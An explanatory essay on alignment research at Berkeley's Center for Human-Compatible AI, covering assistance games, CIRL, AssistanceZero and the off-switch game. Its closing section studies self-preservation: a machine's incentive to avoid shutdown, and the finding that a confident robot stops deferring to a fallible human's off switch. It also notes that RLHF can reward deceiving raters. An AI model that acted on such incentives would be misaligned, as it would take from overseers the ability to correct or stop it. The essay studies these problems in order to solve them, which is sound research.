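# Robotics and AI alignment research at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and what working together produced

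## Who came together at Berkeley and what each side brought

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want, including what they failed to write down. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched it in August 2016. Two of his co-investigators at Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were roboticists. Dragan specialized in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of robots that work with or near people, including how each infers the other's intentions. Over the next few years, several students worked with both Russell and the roboticists, and some of their joint papers became standard references in alignment research.

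That history bears on the practical question of whether it is worth training researchers in both robotics and alignment (cross-training), usually through joint supervision or joint papers. Answering it requires first knowing who these people were, what they already knew, and how much they actually worked together.

### The launch and the money

UC Berkeley announced the center on 29 August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, provided the founding money, recommending $5,555,550 over five years. Its grant page lists seven co-investigators and collaborators besides Russell: Abbeel, Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

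The same page lists topics the center might study, including learning human values from text and video, handling loosely defined terms such as "health" and "death", the effect of human inconsistency on value systems, and tradeoffs among people. Robots are not on the list. Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and to support Russell, whom it considered more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It did not fund the center to bring roboticists and alignment theorists together.

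Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good. Reaching that level of spending would be difficult, because the grant came to about $1.1 million a year if spread evenly, and Russell's other funding (roughly $2.1 million in all, most of it from a ten-year award) was largely committed already.

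It is unclear whether the forecast was right. On reputation, Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, cites a 2017 note by Open Philanthropy staff and attributes to Daniel Dewey the view that there was some evidence the center was helping the technical safety field grow. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, awarded in January 2021, an amount updated in 2024. The funder doubled its grant, so it was presumably not disappointed. Neither fact shows how much the center spent in 2018, and both opinions of the center come from the funder's side.

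### The mathematics they had in common

Russell, Abbeel and Dragan worked on different problems but formulated them in much the same way, relying mostly on five ideas.

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system tries to maximize the total. A fruit farm that pays its pickers by the kilogram is using a reward function that leaves out bruising, so a picker who thinks only of the pay will handle the berries roughly. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum, R = w·φ, where φ lists the features that could matter (kilograms picked, share of fruit bruised) and the weights w, written as θ in some papers, represent how much the person cares about each. The farmer gave bruising a weight of zero despite caring about it.

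A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. In a drive to work, the state is the junction the driver has reached and the actions are the turns available there. The transition probabilities give the chance of meeting a jam on each road, and the reward function subtracts a point for every minute. Solving the MDP means finding a policy, or rule for picking an action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what happens next, so it makes no difference how the driver got to the junction.

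In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. For example, someone boiling pasta cannot see how firm it is inside. She has a belief, which is a probability for each degree of doneness, and she updates it by Bayes' rule whenever she bites a piece. Biting doesn't cook the pasta, but a good policy includes it because the information helps her decide when to drain the pot. This matters for alignment when the hidden part of the state is what a person wants, because asking the person is then worth doing.

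Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual MDP problem: an observer sees behavior and infers the reward function that would explain it. At the launch, Russell gave the example of a robot that watches people drag themselves out of bed and go to the trouble of making a latte, and so learns something about how much they value coffee at that hour.

People make mistakes, however, so the observer needs a model of error. The usual model is a noisily rational human, who picks option a with probability proportional to exp(β·u(a)), where u(a) is the option's value and β is how reliable the person is. Suppose one supermarket queue is five minutes shorter than another. The probability that a shopper joins the shorter queue is 73% if β is 0.2 per minute, 99% if β is 1, and 50% if β is 0. The formula lets an observer learn from imperfect behavior, because one odd choice makes a hypothesis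 about the person's preferences less likely without ruling it out.

The formula is also wrong in known ways. Russell (2020), writing with the center's staff in *Progress Report 2020*, named it as something to improve on because it ignores that people are more accurate when a decision is easy. With a single β, the formula predicts that people are as likely to err in comparing two queues as in comparing two pension plans whenever the same amount is at stake.

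### A worry about objectives

Russell's main contribution was to diagnose a problem with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. At the launch he illustrated the problem with a household robot that is ordered to clean the bath and wipes it with a white dress, because nobody told it that the dress was worth more than a clean bath. He proposed that machines should instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, remain explicitly uncertain about what they are, and treat human behavior as evidence about them.

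*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Russell and Dragan supervised together, explains why better engineering will not remove the alignment problem. Some failures happen because an algorithm performs worse than its designers promised. Hadfield-Menell includes fatal crashes under Tesla's Autopilot among these, and better computer vision would reduce them. A recommendation system that promotes extremist material because such material holds attention has a different defect, since it does well at the objective it has. Making it more capable makes matters worse, because people will use it where more is at stake and it will be better at exploiting the gap between the written objective and the intended one.

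Russell had also posed the technical problem that seemed to offer a way out. In a 1998 paper on learning agents, he asked how an observer could recover a reward function from behavior. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng, then a Berkeley graduate student, published the first algorithms for doing this. They immediately found that many reward functions can explain any given behavior. A reward of zero everywhere explains every behavior, because no action could then be a mistake. Researchers therefore need extra assumptions to choose among reward functions. In much of the later work on learning what people want, they argue over which assumptions to use.

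### Robots that had to deal with people

Ng went on to Stanford, where Abbeel was his student, and in 2004 they turned IRL into a method for teaching machines by demonstration, which they called apprenticeship learning. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates over time. A learner whose feature totals are close to the expert's will therefore score nearly as well as the expert under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones, so it doesn't have to identify them. CHAI's *Our People* credits Abbeel's apprenticeship learning with helicopter aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can perform.

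Pieter Abbeel's helicopter work had shown that inferring a reward function from an expert's demonstrations works on real hardware. The helicopter only had to fly like the expert, so Abbeel did not have to determine what the expert actually wanted. Russell cared most about determining this, because a machine needs to know what the person wanted when it meets situations the expert never demonstrated.

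Dragan came from the robotics doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon, where she had studied the opposite direction of inference, in which people interpret robots. In 2013, she, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalized legible motion, which is robot motion chosen so that a person watching can quickly infer its goal. If an arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together, the efficient path runs nearly straight and leaves the observer guessing until late, while a legible path bulges to the left from the start. The model treats the observer as a kind of IRL system. For each cup, she compares the path so far, plus the most efficient way of finishing it, with the most efficient path from the beginning. The cup's probability falls exponentially as the implied detour grows. The robot then picks the trajectory that gives the true goal a high probability early on. The researchers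 tested the idea by having people watch videos of the motions and stop them once they thought they knew the goal.

Her work on shared control reversed the inference again, with the robot inferring the person's goal. A user steers a robot arm with a crude interface, the robot guesses what the user is reaching for, and the arm executes a blend of (1 − α) times the user's command plus α times the robot's. The more confident the robot is, the larger α can be. If it is confident about the wrong object, it pulls the arm toward that object against the user's commands. This gave experimenters a small, physical case of a machine pursuing the wrong objective, which they could set up in an afternoon and measure.

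The two sides already had ideas in common. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) went from Russell through Ng to Abbeel and came back to Berkeley as a robotics technique, and the observers in Dragan's models reasoned with the same exponential formula that IRL researchers used. The two sides differed more in what they worried about and what they counted as a research result. Russell wanted proofs about machines more capable than any in existence, while Dragan's field expected a study with participants.

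### What working together meant in practice

The collaboration began before the center launched. Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, and Jaime Fernández Fisac's interest began there. Russell credits the center's courses with drawing in students such as Fisac and Smitha Milli. By June, more than two months before the launch, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan had circulated their first joint paper on assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose goal it has to learn.

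Joint supervision is the best-documented part of the collaboration. Russell and Dragan co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee, and Abbeel and Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, were members. In the acknowledgments, Hadfield-Menell thanks Dragan for teaching him experimental rigor and for her insight into practical human-robot interaction, Russell for teaching him to do careful research and for discussing the bigger picture behind a project, and Abbeel for helping him develop as a mentor. People are generous in acknowledgments, but these are unusually specific and match the division of labor one would expect from the advisers' earlier work. Funding for the thesis was also mixed, coming both from CHAI, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, and from the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Robotics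 Initiative.

Not everyone got this mixture. CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of student profiles from the center's early years, lists Russell as the only supervisor of Daniel Filan, who worked on whether an AI system would rewrite its own goals, and Griffiths as the adviser of Vael Gates, a neuroscience student. Milli, still an undergraduate, wrote a paper on robot obedience with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. The core group was small. When Russell (2017) presented its results to a workshop that January, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, he credited Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Dragan, Abbeel and Griffiths as collaborators.

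The student profiles mention weekly research meetings, and by 2020 the center had two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. According to Russell, the graduate students valued informal contact, such as mentoring one another and mixing with others at the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR, the university's larger AI group), even more than the courses and seminars.

It is harder to establish whether the groups shared a workspace. Russell wrote in 2020 that the center was inside BAIR's new space at Berkeley Way West until COVID-19. Fierce Sensors' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, an article on an industry partnership that Facebook AI (2019) announced on 1 June 2019, reported that the space would open "this summer". Education Snapshots' *University of California, Berkeley College of Engineering* lists the interior as completed in 2020. On either date,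 the groups had well under a year there together before the pandemic. There is no documentation that they worked in the same place from 2016 to 2018, when they wrote most of the early papers, so any argument that proximity produced the results lacks evidence for those years.

### An experiment only in a loose sense

The cross-training at Berkeley was not a natural experiment. Nobody randomly assigned students to joint or single supervision, and there was no matched group at a similar university without the roboticists. The collaboration also had no clear starting date, because the course and the paper came before the center's launch.

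The center and its students also selected each other. BAIR's admissions committee, which included several CHAI investigators, noticed a growing number of applicants who named CHAI in their statements. Someone who applies to Berkeley to work on alignment with a roboticist, and gets in, would probably have done good work under other arrangements. The center's success stories are selective too. In a 2020 report on its accomplishments, Russell and his staff profiled alumni they already judged likely to make substantial contributions. These profiles can show that cross-trained people sometimes do well, but not how often, because they leave out the other alumni.

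Statements that people made before they knew the outcome, such as the 2016 forecast, are still useful evidence because they are hard to distort afterwards. Comparing students within the center also helps a little. Russell supervised both Filan and Hadfield-Menell at the same university in the same period, but only one of them also had a roboticist as a supervisor. Two students are far too few, though, to rule out the effects of individual talent and taste.

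The papers are probably the best evidence of what each side brought, because a reader can see what each result required. If a result depends on a model of human error that HRI researchers were already using, or on an experiment that only a robotics lab was equipped to run, robotics made an identifiable contribution. If a proof still works when a reader replaces "robot" with "program", the roboticists' names on the paper are weaker evidence of such a contribution. Even when the contribution is clear, Russell's students might have been able to pick up the same tool by reading about it.

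## Assistance games, in which a robot must learn the person's goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the joint paper that the Berkeley group circulated in June 2016, models a robot that has to help a person without knowing at first what she wants. The model, called CIRL after the paper's initials, is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's goal, which only she knows. CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game, and later Berkeley work on the subject builds on it.

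### Why watching a person is not enough

To align a robot with a person, designers could have it use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer her reward function and then maximize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan. The first is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own. In Russell's example, a robot that learned how much someone values her morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward, so that whatever it learns about coffee makes it better at bringing her some.

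The harder flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. A good coffee teacher would show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the steam button does, or make an undrinkable cup under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because none of it is efficient coffee-making. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave a starker example. If a person describes her goal in words, a system that relies on IRL can't treat the words as a description and can only learn from them how she would like it to talk.

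### The rules of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a small kitchen as an example of such a game. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato), and the robot doesn't know which. At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both score 1 if they finish the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.

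Formally, a CIRL game is a Markov decision process (MDP) with two players, a human and a robot, and a reward parameter θ that only the human knows. It has a set of states S (here, the food already prepared), sets of actions Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot, and transition probabilities T. The parameter θ comes from a set Θ (here, the two recipes), and the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on it. A distribution P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ discounts later rewards.

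The game begins with a random draw from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state, choose an action, and see the other's action. They receive the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot use the reward to infer θ. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but each has a reason to do so because it raises their shared reward.

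Alan Fern and colleagues had already modeled assistance with a hidden goal in 2014. But their model treated the person as part of the robot's environment, so she had no reason to change her behavior for the robot's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player in the game. They contrasted this game with the economists' principal-agent problem, in which an employer has to find incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. The robot in CIRL has no such desires, and it goes wrong only because it lacks information.

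### All the robot has to remember

Cooperative games in which each player sees different things are usually very hard to solve. A player may have to reason about everything the other could have observed, and the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could apply a reduction that Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues had developed in control theory.

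The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomato if you want soup". Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker who must infer θ, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. By Theorem 1, this POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, so a kitchen with 100 possible states and two recipes gives 200. The theorem also shows that for any pair of policies in the original game, the POMDP has a policy that earns the same total reward.

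The robot can therefore forget most of what has happened. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. If the person's choices have made soup 95% likely, the robot needs to know that probability and what is on the counter now, but not the order in which she chopped things.

The problem remains difficult because of the number of actions available to the coordinator. Each one combines a robot action with a rule that assigns the human an action for every possible θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| of them. If the human and the robot have four actions each, the coordinator has 64 with two recipes and more than four million with ten.

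Malik and colleagues eliminated this explosion two years later. An algorithm that plans backward from the end of the game has already computed the robot's planned response to each action the person might take. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out her best action for each θ and discard every other rule. It then has to choose only among the robot's own actions, of which there are four in the kitchen, however many recipes there are. They proved that this shortcut preserves the optimal solution and reduces the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of order |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. In their tests, exact solution methods ran several orders of magnitude faster. The shortcut also works if the person makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how good each action is given the robot's plan.

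### Why an expert gives a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated apprenticeship learning as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the person demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone. They asked whether the person should demonstrate as an expert would, by collecting as much reward as she can on her own turn, and answered with an example about office supplies.

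A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. It watches her make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Theorem 2 shows that the robot does best in the deployment phase if it treats θ as equal to the mean of its belief. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ) and making 50 paperclips and 50 staples is worth 50, so the robot should make staples if the mean is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and some of each in between. An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. A robot that sees two staples and assumes an expert made them concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, and the robot then makes 50 of each.

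Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. The table adds up her reward from both phases.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

On her own turn, she earns 1.02 from two staples and 1 from one of each. She should make one of each, because two staples, the expert choice, would gain her 0.02 but mislead the robot into making only staples, which would lose her about 4.

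She should switch where the two totals are equal. Setting 92(1 − θ) = 51 gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits she should make one of each. If the robot learns that she behaves this way, it has no reason to change its responses. Two staples now imply a mean θ of about 0.22, so its best response is still 90 staples, and one of each still implies a mean of 0.5. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. This proves Theorem 3, that in some apprenticeship games the expert demonstration is not the person's best response to a robot that expects an expert.

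The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one the average benefit is small. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because the person changes her behavior in only 11% of cases. The benefit of teaching depends on how often it would change what the robot does.

### A teaching method with roots in robotics

In CIRL, the person chooses her actions with the robot's inference in mind, so to compute good lessons in larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to predict what a robot would infer from each possible demonstration. Dragan's work on legible motion had dealt with the reverse problem, in which the robot has to make its goal clear to a person. The four authors call their approximate method analogous to earlier work on actions that communicate something hidden, and they cite Dragan and Srinivasa's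 legible motion alongside research on describing things in natural language.

The teaching algorithm also uses a result from Abbeel's work on apprenticeship learning, that policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward. It starts from the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect to see from someone with the true preferences θ. It then picks the path τ that maximizes φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖². The first term, φ(τ)·θ, is the reward that the person collects along the path. The subtracted term penalizes a path whose feature totals differ from φ_θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to teach more clearly.

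These contributions to the algorithm can be traced to robotics, but the theorems would hold equally well for software that doesn't control a robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation. A teacher steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each episode, and then the robot started from a random position and acted alone. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features, each centered on a point of the map. They compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one for each of 500 random sets of reward parameters. In their example, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that area is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward.

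Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. The robot lost less reward because of not knowing the true parameters, and the rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones. All the F statistics for the difference exceeded 962, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, though F does not measure the size of the improvement. The teacher was not a person but an algorithm with an accurate model of how the robot learned, so the simulation shows how much an ideal teacher could gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users of such systems would also start giving demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, but they did not test this.

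They also varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and an intermediate assumption worked best. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behavior cannot distinguish between the many reward functions for which the demonstrated path is optimal.

### Teachers who make mistakes

The optimal pair of policies in CIRL requires a perfectly rational human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, by Fisac, Gates and colleagues including Griffiths and Dragan (2017), assumes a noisily rational one instead and takes its model of teaching from cognitive science. The person is pedagogic, which means that she considers what her actions will convey to the robot. The robot is pragmatic, which means that it interprets her actions on the assumption that she chose them with this in mind. People communicate this way in ordinary conversation.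 If a guest praises only the soup, the cook can infer that the guest liked the main course less.

In the noisily rational formula, the value of an action is now Q, the team's expected total reward after that action. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This makes the problem circular, because Q depends on the robot's future beliefs, which themselves depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues therefore had to solve for both together. They worked backward from the end of the game, and at each step they looked for a policy and an interpretation that were consistent with each other.

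In one of their kitchen scenarios, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. When she waits, a pragmatic robot takes the pause as evidence for soup, because a person who wanted salad would have added spinach. A robot that uses standard IRL keeps making salad. With four recipes and a reliability β of 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. At β = 1, where the person's behavior is very noisy, the figures were 29% and 24%. Teaching therefore helps a great deal if the teacher is fairly reliable. These results are again computed, with a simulated person who behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

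### Agreeing on a code without meeting

Fisac and colleagues pointed out that a person and a robot can each follow an optimal policy and still fail together, a problem that better models of human error do not remove. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue for red works just as well if both players expect it. If the person and the robot use opposite conventions, they will fail every time. People often settle on the obvious option without discussion, but a robot's designer has to know what people find obvious.

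Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded in 2016 that solving the game centrally assumes somebody can program both players, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". An optimal pair of strategies describes the best that two perfectly coordinated players could do, but not how a particular person and robot would get there.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gave a partial answer for players who meet many times. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, responds, and then observes the reward. The two players have to develop a shared language from these interactions alone.

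Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm for each player. Together, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall whose average per round approaches zero as play continues. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture about computational complexity is false. The total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players can agree on a code beforehand, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Nobody yet knows whether players can achieve the faster rate without a code.

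So the players don't need to meet in advance, although meeting helps. But the person has to follow an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, which most people would find harder than explaining what they want. The assistant also gets an exact score after every round.

### When the person is not trying to teach

A pragmatic robot can also go wrong by finding a message in behavior that contains none. For this reason, some alignment researchers have doubted whether robots should be pragmatic at all. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) replied that pragmatic robots are easier to correct and illustrated this with building blocks.

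Two blocks are already stacked and two remain, one for the person and one for the robot. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts her block at the side. That is the only correct move for A and one of two correct moves for B, so a robot that assumes she is ignoring it considers the move twice as likely if she wants A as if she wants B. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, it rises to 2b/(1 + b), no matter how rational the robot assumes she is. When b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot builds B, and a person who wants A has no move that would prevent this.

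A pragmatic robot takes into account that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, since that would have made her goal clear. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and the person incurs no penalty for sending it. They call such a robot corrigible, meaning open to correction, because the person can always get the shape she wants.

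Their argument works for people who know how the robot will interpret them, but with other people the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one. Suppose that b is 20% and that people want A 20% of the time. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. If people aren't teaching, and choose at random between the two correct moves when they want B, the pragmatic robot misreads half of those who want B. It is then right 60% of the time, from all of the 20% who want A and half of the 80% who want B. With people who do teach, it is always right. A designer who chooses the pragmatic robot gives up some average performance with unsuspecting users so that informed users can always overrule the robot's first guess. That may well be a good trade for a machine that could do serious harm.

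### Building houses in Minecraft

Each of these kitchen and block games has only a few possible goals. In larger games, researchers can avoid part of the coordination problem by modeling how people behave and then training only the assistant. Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, justified this approach in 2020 by showing that if the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant for that person is a POMDP with one decision-maker. They also compared assistance with the usual approach of learning a reward function, and found that an assistant could satisfy people's preferences better. However, when the person's policy is fixed, the assistant's performance depends on how accurate the model of the person is.

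Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, applied this approach to a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They presented assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward a model for deceiving them. It also gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants rather than on her rating, and the assistant benefits from asking when the answer would change what it does.

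Their test was a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten block types (one of them air), and an assistant that can't see the plan helps her. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each incorrect one loses them both a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

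PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. It had to learn what the person was building and how to help at the same time, and its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Even the best version of PPO built only 7% of the house.

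AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

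They then looked for a better simulated person, using 18 recorded sessions with five human players. Models that chose actions only for their reward, including one that approximated the noisily rational human of the earlier papers, predicted people badly. They also built much too fast. After ten minutes, real players had finished 80% of a house and the noisily rational model had finished 99%. A model that only imitated the recordings had finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and reached 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with other simulated people. This is a problem for the earlier theory, which relied on the noisily rational human for most of its results about imperfect people.

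Sixteen people built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that had learned by imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues meant the imitation assistant to stand in for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in which a language model learns to copy good answers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the human helper 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

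This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce something people find useful. The comparison with current training methods is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF itself, because they saw no good way to rate a single move such as a step to the left. The imitation assistant was also trained on only about nine recorded sessions of a human expert helping someone, in addition to 10,000 simulated sessions of solo building.

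They also sketched how to train a language model in this way. The actions would be chat messages. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would know the real task. The designers would still have to trust the judge and write task descriptions that captured what users care about.

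### What assistance games are for

Hadfield-Menell made modest claims for the approach. On AXRP he described assistance games as first of all an analytical tool, a way to state assumptions about people and machines and work out what follows. He included the off-switch game and inverse reward design, two later Berkeley projects, in the same family. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what someone worried about existential risk from AI should not expect from assistance games, he replied that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce that risk. A system powerful enough to be a threat would have to keep track of its uncertainty about human goals, and he thought the inference methods of 2021 were not good enough for that. He did expect benefits for ordinary products, such as a recommendation system that could pursue a company's qualitative goals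 instead of clicks.

AssistanceZero weakens his technical objection a little, since its network keeps a usable estimate over an enormous number of goals. But every goal in that game is a grid of blocks, and the researchers could learn what goals look like from a collection of houses that people had built. Nobody has a comparable collection of everything a person might want from a very capable machine. Hadfield-Menell also stressed in the interview that designers cannot choose how people behave. Biology and upbringing limit how much people can convey about their goals at a given moment, and improving the robot's algorithm will not change that.

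He connected assistance games to his work on motion planning early in his doctorate, when he had to make sure that the tests and simulations measured what he actually wanted. He could do that informally because a mistake in the lab meant another attempt or some broken hardware. Outside the lab, designers often have to get the goal right the first time, and he saw assistance games as a way to study the part of the job he had been doing by hand.

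## The off-switch game, on when a robot should let itself be turned off

A person who sees that her robot has misunderstood her will want to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when the robot would let her. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the machine's reward, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley group instead used the CIRL setup, in which the robot maximizes the person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

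### Act, switch off or wait

Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut back an old apple tree. The cut is worth U to the owner, and U may be negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options. It can cut without asking her, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for her to allow the cut or switch the robot off. A rational owner allows the cut only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

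Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, since the decision-maker can always ignore it. Here the owner's choice gives the robot information about whether U is above or below zero.

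The argument works only if the owner's choice depends on U. If lightning might hit the off switch, the robot would learn nothing about the tree by waiting to see whether it did. A robot that models its owner as such a random event never gains by waiting for her.

### Why confidence weakens deference

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Cutting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a rational owner has an expected value of 6, because she allows the cut only if U is +10.

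Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She blocks some good cuts and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth 6(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 6 − 10ε. This exceeds 2 only if ε is below 0.4. That limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the cut is good.

| Probability that U = +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10ε | 0.40 |
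| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10ε | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | 0.01 |

In each row, the limit equals the robot's estimate of the probability that the cut is bad. The robot therefore defers only to people it thinks make fewer mistakes than it would. An owner who is right 90% of the time can stop the robot when it is 60% confident, but not when it is 95% confident. The calculation is the same whether or not the robot's confidence is justified.

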